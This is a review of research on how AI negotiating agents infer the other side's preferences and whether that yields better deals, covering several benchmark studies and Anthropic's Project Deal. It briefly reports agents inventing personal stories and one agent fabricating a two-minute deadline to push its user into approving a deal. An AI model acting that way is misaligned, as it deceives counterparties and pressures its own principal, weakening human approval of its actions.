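In Project Deal, a participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. While looking for a bicycle, the agent wrote that it had been walking so long its boots had holes in them. A seller who took this as a sign of how badly Rowan needed a bike would have mistaken the persona for information about Rowan. Another agent made up a story about being busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

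### *Mind or Message?*

The last step in the chain, estimating priorities from the transcript, is the easiest to study because researchers can assign the agents their priorities and check the estimates against them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind or Message?* with 160 negotiations between language models.

They wrote 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supplier contract with five issues. Each issue had five options, so there were 3,125 possible deals. Each side received a private table of points that added up to 100 over the five issues. Two issues were worth trading because the sides valued them differently, as with price and delivery for the oven. On another issue, the sides wanted opposite things equally strongly, and a fourth mattered little to either. On the last, both wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed. Each side's reservation value was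 30 per cent of the most it could get.

Two families of models negotiated each scenario, with each family playing each side. They did this once when told to describe their priorities truthfully and once when allowed to misrepresent them. They reached agreement 96 per cent of the time, in about six turns. The deals fell 20.5 per cent short of the maximum combined value, and only 0.7 per cent were Pareto-efficient. In 77 per cent of deals, the agents failed to choose the best option on the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome.

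For comparison, a deal picked at random from those both sides would accept wastes 24 per cent of the value and misses the shared interest 75 per cent of the time. The agents therefore gained a little from negotiating, but did no better than chance on the shared issue. They wasted 21.6 per cent of the value when they were allowed to mislead and 19.5 per cent when they were not. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so deliberate concealment was evidently not their main obstacle.

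Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and had a model read each one from both sides under nine conditions, for a total of 2,880 sets of questions. In eight of the conditions, the model had to name the partner's top priority, rank all five issues, identify any shared interest and estimate the partner's reservation value.

| Condition | Top priority right (%) | Shared interest found (%) | Error in reservation value (points) |
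|---|---|---|---|
| Reader takes the negotiator's place | 51.2 | 36.9 | 22.9 |
| Reader is an outsider | 53.8 | 35.0 | 22.7 |
| Outsider whose own points match the partner's | 66.6 | 34.1 | 22.2 |
| Outsider whose own points are opposed to the partner's | 51.6 | 35.3 | 22.3 |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5 | 36.2 | 23.3 |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2 | 39.4 | 22.8 |
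| Partner described as senior | 52.8 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8 | 34.1 | 22.3 |

Guessing would identify the top priority 20 per cent of the time, so the conversation did give the reader some useful information. When it took the negotiator's place, it ordered about three-quarters of all pairs of issues correctly, compared with half by guessing. Its average confidence was 0.54 when it had the top priority right and 0.52 when it had it wrong, so confidence was no help in spotting mistakes.

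An error of 23 points in the reservation value is large when the true value is about 30. Describing the partner as senior raised both the estimates and the error by 1.1 points, which suggests that nearly all the estimates were already too high. An agent that thinks the dealer needs 53 points when he would settle for 30 will offer him far more than necessary, or give up on a deal he would have taken.

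#### Projection

The two outsider conditions in the middle of the table test for projection, which is assuming that others want what you want. Both used the same transcript and differed only in the reader's own table of points, which contained no information about the partner. A reader that relied only on the transcript would have given the same answers in both conditions. But the reader named the partner's top priority correctly 67 per cent of the time when its own priorities matched the partner's and 52 per cent when they were opposed.

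The higher score doesn't show better understanding, because a reader that knows nothing about the partner can name its own top priority and be right whenever the two match. The reader's accuracy with opposed priorities was close to its accuracy in the ordinary conditions, probably because the two negotiators in every scenario already had different top priorities, so naming its own didn't help there either.

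Some projection is reasonable when there is little evidence, since people often want similar things. In a negotiation it works badly, because the best trades come from differences in what the two sides want. Projection can lead an agent to the fixed-sum error that Thompson and Hastie found in people.

The result also matters for benchmark design. A model that predicts other people's preferences from what it would choose in their place will score well if the characters in the test have those same preferences. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for partners whose preferences match the reader's and partners whose preferences don't.

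#### Right about a mistaken belief

In the ninth condition, the reader took a negotiator's place and answered a second-order question about what the partner believed that negotiator's top priority was. The answer matched the belief reported from the partner's side 72.5 per cent of the time, but that belief was right only 51 per cent of the time.

A model could predict another agent's belief more accurately than that belief matches the facts, because predicting a belief and forming a correct one draw on different evidence. Suppose the café owner's agent spends its first messages complaining about the price, and the dealer's agent wrongly concludes that price matters most to her. Her agent can predict that conclusion by looking back at its own complaints. To learn what the dealer wants, it needs information that his agent may never have shared. NegotiationToM's answer key records what speakers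 have conveyed so far, so a model would score well on it by predicting what the other agent has concluded from the conversation.

A negotiator that always assumed its partner had read it correctly would have matched the partner's belief only 51 per cent of the time, so the reader was not relying on that assumption alone. But a single model answered all the questions for both sides, so predicting the partner's belief largely meant predicting how the same model would interpret the same text. The match might be worse if the two sides used different models, as they often would in a real market.

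#### Do better estimates go with better deals?

Li and colleagues divided the 154 completed negotiations by how accurately the reader had estimated the partners' preferences. The more accurate group wasted 20.0 per cent of the available value and secured the shared interest in 27 per cent of deals, compared with 21.3 per cent and 19 per cent for the less accurate group. The difference in wasted value is tiny, and with so few deals, the eight-point gap in securing the shared interest could easily be chance. The figures also measure the value of a deal to both sides together, so they don't show whether an agent that read its partner well got more for itself.

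This comparison is a weak test of the link between understanding and results. The researchers measured understanding by asking about it after the negotiation, and an agent's answers may not match what guided its offers. One model answered for agents from two families, so some agents' answers came from a different model. Li and colleagues suggest varying how much agents know about their partners beforehand, which would test whether understanding affects results.

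### Where models recover preferences well

Two other studies report more favourable results. In *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1, the offers one side had made in a negotiation. The models had to estimate how much weight that side gave each issue and how much it liked each option. The researchers used these estimates to rank every possible deal from best to worst for that side, then compared the ranking with the true one. The average correlation for each model and type of negotiation ranged from 0.56 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

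The offers came from programs that open with roughly what they want most and concede as the deadline approaches. The prompt told the models that early offers show what a party really wants, and that an issue on which it rarely moves is important to it. This advice fit the programs very well, but it would be less useful against a dealer's agent that opened with a bluff or a cowboy persona.

A simple program can follow the same advice. Kuru and colleagues compared the models with one that looks at each pair of consecutive offers and adds

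$$1 - t$$

to the score of every issue that hasn't changed, where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the negotiation to 1 at the deadline. An issue's weight is its share of the total score. If the dealer's agent holds firm on price and changes the delivery date in every offer, the program puts all the weight on price. Averaged over the five types of negotiation, this program's correlation was 0.78, higher than that of any of the eight models. The best models were more accurate about how much one deal was worth compared with another. They therefore had some advantage, but the task needs less insight into other minds than its name suggests.

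The scoring method also makes these results look better than those of Li and colleagues. Suppose a dealer wants a high price and slow delivery, with a weight of 70 on price and 30 on delivery, and an agent knows what he wants but reverses the weights. Its ranking of the possible deals would still correlate at about 0.7 with the true one, because both rankings put deals that go his way on both issues at the top and deals that go her way on both at the bottom. Yet the agent would miss the trade. Kuru and colleagues' models also had to learn which options the other side liked, so their scores do reflect inference, but a model can score 0.7 and still name the wrong top priority.

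Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, combined offers with what the parties said. Their method starts with a list of hypotheses about a party's preferences and updates the probability of each hypothesis $h$ after every offer $d$ and statement $z$:

$$P(h \mid d, z) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(z \mid h)\,P(h).$$

GPT-4.1 turns each message into a simple statement, such as "prefers issue X". The probability of that statement under a hypothesis is the weight the hypothesis gives to X. Suppose the café owner's agent initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that the dealer puts 70 per cent of his weight on price and that he puts 30 per cent on it. If the dealer's agent says that price matters most, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50 per cent to 70. A second such statement raises it to 84.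 The update is the same if the dealer's agent is lying, because the method assumes that people broadly tell the truth.

The researchers tested the method on a six-party negotiation over building a sports facility. Its estimates had an average squared error of 159, which is a typical error of about 12.6 points. The squared error was 189 (about 13.7 points) when the method used only offers, and 163 (about 12.8 points) when GPT-4.1 estimated the scores directly. Using what the parties said as well as their offers therefore helped a little, but the formal method was barely more accurate than GPT-4.1's direct estimates. None of the three methods estimated reservation values.

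More accurate estimates did not reliably produce more agreement either. When only the leading party used an estimate, all six parties agreed in 46 per cent of runs with the full method and 45 per cent with offers alone, although estimates from offers alone had the largest errors. The parties all agreed in 40 per cent of runs with GPT-4.1's direct estimates and 37 per cent with no explicit estimates.

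These results differ from those of *Mind or Message?* largely because the tasks differ. A model can recover preferences fairly well when the other side's offers follow a known pattern or its statements are honest, and when the scoring gives credit for being roughly right. Li and colleagues' readers saw about six turns of conversation between language models with no fixed pattern of concession, and could also see their own side's points. A delegated negotiation looks more like Li and colleagues' task.

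### The dealer's priorities or his agent's

Each of these studies leaves out part of the chain between a person's preferences and the other agent's estimate of them. Li and colleagues gave the points directly to the agents, and Kuru and colleagues wrote the preferences into the programs, so neither study had a principal whom an agent could misunderstand. Alavi and Nozari included a principal of sorts, but they didn't ask any real consumers what the headphones were worth. No published study seems to have scored an agent's estimate of the other principal separately from its estimate of the other agent.

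The preferences an agent acts on can differ from those of the person it represents. Suppose the dealer puts 70 points on price and 30 on delivery, but in a hurried interview he talks mostly about his vans, and his agent concludes that he cares equally about price and delivery. If the café owner's agent then estimates the dealer's weight on price at 52, the estimate is 2 points from the weight his agent uses but 18 points from his actual weight. A single score would not show whose preferences the café owner's agent had understood, or whether the error came from its own reading or from the dealer's interview.

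The estimate the café owner needs depends on who has final approval of the deal. If the dealer's agent can close the deal alone, it will accept or reject her offer based on its understanding of his priorities, even if that understanding is wrong. If the dealer has to approve the deal, his real priorities matter too, because he may reject terms that his agent accepted.

Even the dealer's approval would be unreliable evidence of what he wants. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes an agent that needed its user's view on a proposed deal over firewood, food and water. The agent invented a two-minute time limit and threatened to finalise the deal unless the user objected in time. If the dealer's agent did that, the café owner's agent would see only that the dealer had accepted, and might mistake his rushed consent for a preference.

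A study could separate the two estimates by first measuring the person's preferences. Researchers would have real people make choices that reveal their priorities, as Ellis and Huang did, and then have each person brief an agent in their own words. After the negotiation, the researchers would compare the other side's estimate with both the person's choices and the agent's own account of what the person wanted.

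## Turning knowledge of the other side into a better deal

An agent that has estimated the other side's priorities correctly still has to turn that estimate into a good deal. Researchers have studied this step by writing programs that act on their own estimates, and by telling language models the other side's priorities instead of having the models infer them.

### Programs that act on what they infer

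In *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015), pairs of programs play a trading game called Colored Trails. Each player gets four coloured chips and starts in the middle of a board of 25 coloured tiles. To step onto a tile, a player has to hand in a chip of the same colour. Each player has a goal tile that the other doesn't know. A step towards the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and an unused chip is worth 50.

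The players take turns proposing how to redistribute the chips until one accepts or withdraws, and both lose a point every round. One player may need a white chip and have a spare grey one while the other is in the opposite position, so both can gain from a trade, as in the oven example.

The simplest program, which the researchers call zero-order, doesn't consider its partner's goal. It learns from experience which kinds of offer the partner accepts, and gives an offer $O$ the value

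$$b(O)\,\pi(O) + \bigl(1-b(O)\bigr)\,\pi(D_0),$$

where $b(O)$ is its estimate of the probability that the partner will accept, $\pi(O)$ is its own score if the partner does, and $\pi(D_0)$ is its score with the chips it started with. It then proposes the offer with the highest value, unless accepting the partner's last offer or withdrawing would be better.

Under the same rule, a better estimate can lead the agent to make an offer that is better for the café owner. Suppose walking away is worth 50 points to her. Her agent thinks the dealer is 90 per cent likely to accept fast delivery at his price, which would give her 70 points, and 60 per cent likely to accept the deal that would give her 77.5. By the formula, the first offer is worth 68 points and the second 66.5, so the agent proposes the first. If it then learns enough about the dealer to raise its 60 per cent estimate to 95, the second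 offer is worth about 76 points, so the agent proposes that one.

A first-order program also infers its partner's goal from the partner's offers. If the partner offers a grey chip for a black one, the program rules out every goal tile for which that trade wouldn't raise the partner's score. A second-order program also considers what its own offers reveal, so it can choose an offer that makes its goal obvious or one that disguises it.

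Two zero-order programs can trade well, gaining over 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 turns at the best settings. But each gains more by being stubborn, and if both keep repeating the same offer, the negotiation fails. A first-order program prevents this by finding a trade that the stubborn partner will accept, but the stubborn partner then gets the larger share.

Second-order programs typically scored higher than first-order partners, regardless of which made the first offer. They had no such advantage over zero-order partners, which don't interpret offers and so can't be informed or misled by them. Second-order reasoning may therefore affect how two sides divide the gain even when, as in the oven example, they can find the trade without it.

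De Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students play against the programs. The students scored 60 points more than the zero-order program, 50 points less than the first-order one and about the same as the second-order one. The first-order program did well against people even though it had lost out to a simpler program. These differences may be larger than usual, because the researchers chose games in which they expected the three programs to get different results.

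The same researchers also found in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022) that programs gained little from theory of mind in highly predictable settings but more in settings that kept changing.

Unlike a language model, all these programs have a rule that turns their estimates into offers, so they can't predict what the other side will do and then fail to act on the prediction.

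### A car purchase with the other side's priorities supplied

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models benefit from knowing what the other side wants. A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car purchase: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each side has private weights for these terms, drawn at random for every negotiation. The researchers score each side's deal from 0 (the worst contract it could sign) to 1 (its ideal contract). Walking away also counts as 0.

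Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download. In some conditions, one or both received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into "critical", "important" and "flexible". The prompt also explained how to exploit the list: demand something in return for whatever the other side needed, and leave the other side just enough to accept the deal. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition.

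| Who received the list | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 (0.015) | 0.446 (0.018) | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 (0.014) | 0.440 (0.018) | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 (0.015) | 0.402 (0.019) | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 (0.012) | 0.419 (0.018) | 1.148 | 14% |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which are estimates of how much each average would vary by chance. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. When only the buyer had it, neither average changed by more than 0.016.

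The models did take the list into account. Another language model read their reasoning and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important preferences and got the direction right. Informed buyers scored above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. In one negotiation, before any offers, an informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. It planned to push on trade-in value and down payment, which mattered little to the seller.

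Because the models were given the answers, these scores mostly show that they read the prompt. The scores provide little evidence about whether a model could have worked out the preferences itself, although uninformed agents did better than chance.

The list also helped the two sides find better trades, but the buyer got the benefit. Their combined total was highest when both had the list, and in a second experiment it cut the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053.

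### Did the information hurt the seller?

The seller's loss of 0.044 is a difference between two averages, and both are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.018^2 + 0.019^2} \approx 0.026,$$

so the loss is about 1.7 standard errors, less than the 2 that researchers usually require. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.095 to a gain of 0.007. These figures don't establish that the list harmed the seller, but they make a worthwhile gain very unlikely. The buyer's gain is about 3.3 standard errors and so is unlikely to be chance.

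However, the averages leave out negotiations that ended without a deal, and there were more of these when only the seller had the list. If each counts as 0, informing the seller lowers the seller's average from 0.388 to 0.314, or by roughly 2.4 standard errors. The buyer's gain disappears, with an average of 0.561 compared with 0.566.

The failure rates seem to vary a lot by chance, so this may not be evidence of harm. Cosentino and colleagues ran the condition without lists in both experiments, and 13 per cent of negotiations failed in one and 5 per cent in the other. They also repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1, another model that anyone can download. Informing the seller hardly changed that model's failure rate (10 per cent, compared with 11), while the buyer's average rose by 0.070 and the seller's fell by only 0.016. The safer conclusion is that the information brought sellers no reliable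 gain.

A better-informed seller might have profited more. The seller could learn from the list that a low price mattered more to the buyer than a luxury interior, but not how large a price cut would make up for the wrong interior. The list also left out the buyer's reservation value, even though the seller's instructions were to offer just enough to be acceptable. Both models date from 2025 and negotiated only against copies of themselves, so newer models, or different models facing each other, may do better.

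### What each offer gave and gained

Final scores can't show whether an agent traded badly or simply had a tough opponent. The researchers therefore calculated two numbers for each new offer. The first is the concession toward the partner,

$$c = \sum_{f} \max(0,\; d_f\,\Delta_f),$$

where the sum covers every term $f$ that the agent's reasoning mentions as something the partner cares about. $\Delta_f$ is the change since the agent's last offer, as a fraction of the possible range, and $d_f$ is $+1$ if the agent thinks the partner wants more of that term and $-1$ if it thinks the partner wants less. The second number is the agent's own gain,

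$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k,$$

which averages the changes on the agent's own $K$ most important terms. The sign of its weight $\theta_k$ makes a change count as positive if the agent wants it.

Suppose a seller thinks the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery. The seller's top two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value. It lowers the price by 0.1 of the range and shortens delivery by 0.2, so $c = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$ and $g = (-0.1 + 0)/2 = -0.05$. It has made a concession without asking for anything in return. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 0.3, $c$ is still 0.3, but $g = (-0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1$.

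When agents made concessions, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. With Qwen, the only side with the list got the least in return for its concessions. With DeepSeek-R1, sellers' own gain was negative in every condition, even when they had no list, so the list can't be the only cause.

The second measure makes the agents look like worse traders than they are. If the two sides want opposite things on price, any price change that pleases the partner lowers the agent's own gain. The measure also scores each offer separately. If a seller cuts the price because the buyer has just agreed to wait longer for the car, the measure counts the cut as a concession with nothing in return.

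The final contracts are stronger evidence of bad trading. When the two sides wanted different options for model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept it, with an average difference of less than $1,000. Price made up only 17 per cent of the buyer's utility and options of this kind more than half, so the sellers had reason to ask for a higher price in return for these concessions.

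### Prompting a model to think about the other side

Researchers can also prompt agents to reason about each other without telling them anything new. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with DialToM, tests this with a version of the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. They have five rounds to agree, and both get nothing if they fail.

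The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. Some agents answered directly and some reasoned step by step. Others first described their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Six models played 2,700 games. The main score was how closely an agent's behaviour matched what the researchers expected of a person with the assigned character. They expected a greedy proposer, for example, to start by asking for at least 70 per cent. An agent could therefore score higher without getting a better deal.

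Proposers who considered the other player made opening offers about 16 cents closer to the expected behaviour than proposers who reasoned step by step. But proposers who didn't reason at all were also 14 cents closer than the step-by-step group, so thinking about the other player added very little. Seven of the eight significant effects of the reasoning prompts disappeared when the researchers allowed for similarities among the ten games played with each set-up. The effect on opening offers remained but was weaker.

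They also ran a small check on newer models, with ten games per set-up. Greedy proposers facing selfless responders could take up to $100 in total. The table shows how much these proposers took when neither side reasoned first and when both sides described their own and each other's mental states.

| Model | No reasoning prompt | Theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $85 | $55 |
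| GPT-5.2 | $80 | $58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $90 | $89 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $60 | $78 |

The prompt also sometimes changed how often responders accepted offers. When GPT-5.4 nano played a selfless proposer and a fair responder, they agreed in 30 per cent of games without the prompt and 60 per cent with it. Thinking about the other side can evidently change what agents offer and accept, but the direction of the change depends on the model. Both players got the same prompt, so these games can't show whether an agent benefits when only it gets the prompt.

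### Planning, agreeableness and anchoring

The sellers in the car purchase may have failed to profit because they planned badly, because their training made them too agreeable, or because the first price mentioned influenced them too much.

Cosentino and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the agents plan poorly over several turns. To test whether a simple structure would help, they required both agents to fill in a plan before each offer, naming one term to concede, one to demand in return and the resulting package. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13 to 20 per cent and the deals were no closer to Pareto efficiency. The seller's average rose from 0.440 to 0.463, which could easily be due to chance.

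In one negotiation, the buyer offered a down payment of 15 per cent in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each plan makes sense by itself, but the seller's undoes the buyer's. Both sides had to make plans, so any advantage in claiming value could have cancelled out, but good plans should still have produced more efficient deals.

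A more direct test of planning would have the language model estimate the other side's priorities and a program choose the offers, as in Colored Trails. If the deals improved, the model's choice of offers would have been the problem. Some reasoning models can plan with information they are given, as o3 did in the persuasion game of Moore and colleagues, but the simulated listener in that game made no demands of its own.

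Agreeableness is a plausible explanation because developers train models to be helpful and cooperative. Yadav and colleagues suggest that this training is why their greedy proposers settled for 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, but they didn't test models without it, so this is only a hypothesis. Sensible bargaining could also explain some of their newer results. Against fair and greedy responders, greedy proposers using Claude Opus 4.8 opened with a greedy demand, held out until about the fifth round and then accepted an even split. That is a reasonable choice when the other player keeps refusing and one more refusal would leave both with nothing.

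In the car purchase, Qwen's sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while its buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted. A learned habit of pleasing customers would fit this pattern better than general agreeableness, which should have affected both roles. With DeepSeek-R1, however, buyers were accommodating too.

The prompts may also have made the agents more agreeable. In them, the researchers told agents that making a deal was important and, in the final round, to accept anything better than their reservation value. The researchers had set that value at the worst contract in the permitted range, so the final-round instruction meant accepting almost any offer. Rerunning the experiment without these instructions would show how much they contributed.

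The third possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. In 123 negotiations over sedans, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while how much either side cared about price hardly mattered. If sellers had traded according to their priorities, those who cared most about price should have got higher prices by conceding on other terms.

But the researchers didn't set the opening prices at random, so something else may have influenced both the opening and the final price. When an agent left a term out of an offer, their software filled in the value from the previous offer, which would keep early numbers in place even if the agents weren't biased towards them. Anchoring also wouldn't explain why sellers gave up their preferred models and interiors without getting anything in return.

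Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If anchoring is the problem, a dealer could choose the opening price himself. If his agent is too agreeable, he could forbid it from conceding on delivery unless the other side concedes on price. Neither remedy would make up for poor planning. For that, Cosentino and colleagues suggest having agents search through possible sequences of offers or training them on whole negotiations.

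## Do higher scores go with better negotiation results?

Researchers can directly test whether benchmark scores predict negotiation results by comparing many models' scores with the deals they negotiate. This comparison shows whether the score helps a buyer choose between models. A better way to test whether theory of mind causes better deals is to improve one model's reasoning about other people and check whether its deals improve.

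### Separating theory of mind from general ability

Any comparison across models has to control for general ability, since larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything. The usual correction is the partial correlation, which estimates how closely a score $x$ and an outcome $y$ go together among models of equal general ability $z$:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

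Suppose, as an invented example, that theory-of-mind scores correlate at 0.6 with the value of deals and at 0.8 with general ability, and that general ability correlates at 0.7 with the value of deals. General ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between scores and deal value. Subtracting that from 0.6 leaves 0.04, and dividing by the square root of 0.36 × 0.51 gives a partial correlation of about 0.09. The score by itself would explain 36 per cent of the variation in deal value, but for a buyer who already knew each model's general ability, it would explain less than 1 per cent of what was left.

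If scores and deals correlated at 0.7 instead of 0.6, the partial correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.33. With 20 models, an estimate of 0.09 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.38 to 0.53, which is too wide to be much use. Researchers would need about 86 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3, but the studies below that compare different models use between two and nine.

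Controlling for general test scores can also remove some of theory of mind's real effect, if those tests partly measure it. A buyer needs to know whether the benchmark adds anything to a general test, and a partial correlation near zero would mean that it doesn't. Theory of mind could still be useful in bargaining even if the benchmark adds nothing.

No published study seems to have correlated models' scores on a named theory-of-mind benchmark with the deals they negotiate. Researchers have compared theory-of-mind scores with performance in games other than negotiation, and have compared stronger and weaker models in negotiations.

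### Theory-of-mind scores and dialogue games

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) tested eight freely downloadable models on general benchmarks, dialogue games and separate tests of abilities such as working memory. The theory-of-mind test consisted of the mental-state questions from SimpleToM, such as whether Mary is likely to know that her chips are mouldy.

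They measured the relationships with Kendall's tau, which depends only on how the models rank. For every pair of models, one checks whether the model that did better on one test also did better on the other. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ pairs disagree and there are no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

Eight models make 28 pairs. A tau of 0.33 means that about two-thirds of the pairs are in the same order on both tests, compared with half by chance. The table compares the theory-of-mind test with a test of how well models follow instructions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

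| Game or benchmark | Tau with theory of mind | Tau with instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Private/Shared (tracking what the other party knows) | 0.33 | 0.69* |
| Reference Game (describing a grid so that a partner can pick it out) | 0.25 | 0.62* |
| Wordle with a critic (guessing a word with feedback) | 0.69* | 0.76* |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning problems) | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.29 | 0.64* |

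Private/Shared is the game closest to a delegated negotiator's job. A customer fills in a form with a service agent, and after each turn the model playing the customer has to say what the service agent already knows. The café owner's agent needs the same skill to remember whether it has already mentioned the rival supplier. But scores on the theory-of-mind test correlated only weakly with scores on this game, and much more strongly with scores on a word-guessing game.

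With so few models, a tau has to reach about 0.6 to be significant, so the weaker figures are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Results in all three games had a higher correlation with instruction following than with theory of mind. Momentè and colleagues did not control for instruction following, and they call their analysis of the separate abilities "speculative". The models also answered without reasoning first, and none of the games involves bargaining over conflicting interests.

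### Stronger models and better deals

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison that someone choosing an agent would want, but it uses general benchmarks. Six models from 2024 haggled over an item that cost the seller 40 units of a fictional currency and was worth at most 60 to the buyer. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller and a price below 50 as a win for the buyer. The researchers report that models with higher scores on existing benchmarks tended to negotiate better.

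As sellers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 68 per cent of its games and Gemini 1.5 Flash won 5 per cent. Gemini's average selling price was 40.07, so it made almost no profit. The researchers also gave each agent a personality, which mattered almost as much as the model. Sellers told to be competitive won 65 per cent of the time, and those told to be altruistic won 15 per cent. A principal could therefore lose the advantage of a better model by telling it to be altruistic. The study covered six models and included no theory-of-mind test, so it can't show whether understanding the buyer affected the results.

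#### Opus and Haiku in the office market

Anthropic made a cleaner comparison in Project Deal, the office market in which agents traded their principals' belongings. It ran the market four times with the same 69 employees. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The people, their goods and their instructions stayed the same, so they can't explain differences between the models' results. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

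In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market with a median price of $12. The price estimates are less certain than the count of deals because they cover only items that sold, and those items were not a random sample.

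Anthropic reports no theory-of-mind scores for either model. In its examples, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against one another. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The higher asking price could explain the difference in sale prices even if both agents understood the buyers equally well.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice that their deals were worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Researchers who used customer satisfaction to validate a benchmark could therefore miss differences in deal quality.

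#### Creating value and capturing it

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts that set a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations and grouped the models by capability. The table shows how much of the possible joint profit the agents achieved, ignoring the cost of delay, and how often they agreed on a contract that lost money for one of them.

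| Model tier | Share of possible profit | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% |

General ability clearly helped here, but probably in large part by improving calculation. The prompts gave every agent the formulas for working out profits and told it to reject any contract that would lose it money. An agent that accepted such a contract therefore made an arithmetic error or failed to follow instructions, regardless of how well it understood the other side.

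Ability was less predictive of how the buyer and seller split the profit. When each model bargained against itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the other companies' flagships, although it was about as good at creating value. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did get more. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 per cent.

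The researchers also told the agents how patient to be by giving each a number for how much value it loses with every round of delay. These numbers accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. A principal can choose this setting whichever model she uses. If a theory-of-mind score mainly reflects general ability, these results suggest it would predict a deal's total value better than the principal's share.

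In *PieArena*, Zhu and Cui (2026) describe negotiation as a task that requires theory of mind. They used scenarios from MBA negotiation courses and found that a leading model did at least as well as trained business students. They also profiled how well each agent followed instructions and calculated, and how deceptive and reputable a judge found it. They did not score theory of mind separately, so their results can't show that it is the reason an agent ranks high.

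### Training models to reason about others

Researchers can avoid comparing models that differ in many ways at once by improving a single model's theory of mind. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, using four existing techniques on GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Two were prompts, one to anticipate the user's needs and one to work out the user's knowledge and goals. The third was further training on ExploreToM's stories, and the fourth, applied only to Llama, was the reinforcement learning that Lu and colleagues used.

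None of the techniques significantly improved performance on tasks with a definite goal, such as answering maths and physics questions in conversation, writing code or editing documents. Both prompts improved GPT-4o's ratings in mental-health conversations, from 7.37 to 7.58. But when 100 people talked to the different versions and ranked their replies, they showed no consistent preference.

The techniques did not always raise benchmark scores much either. On a version of HI-TOM rewritten in the first person, the prompts and the story training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49 per cent to between 51 and 52. Such a small improvement is unlikely to change how a model deals with people, so the lack of benefit is weak evidence that theory of mind doesn't matter.

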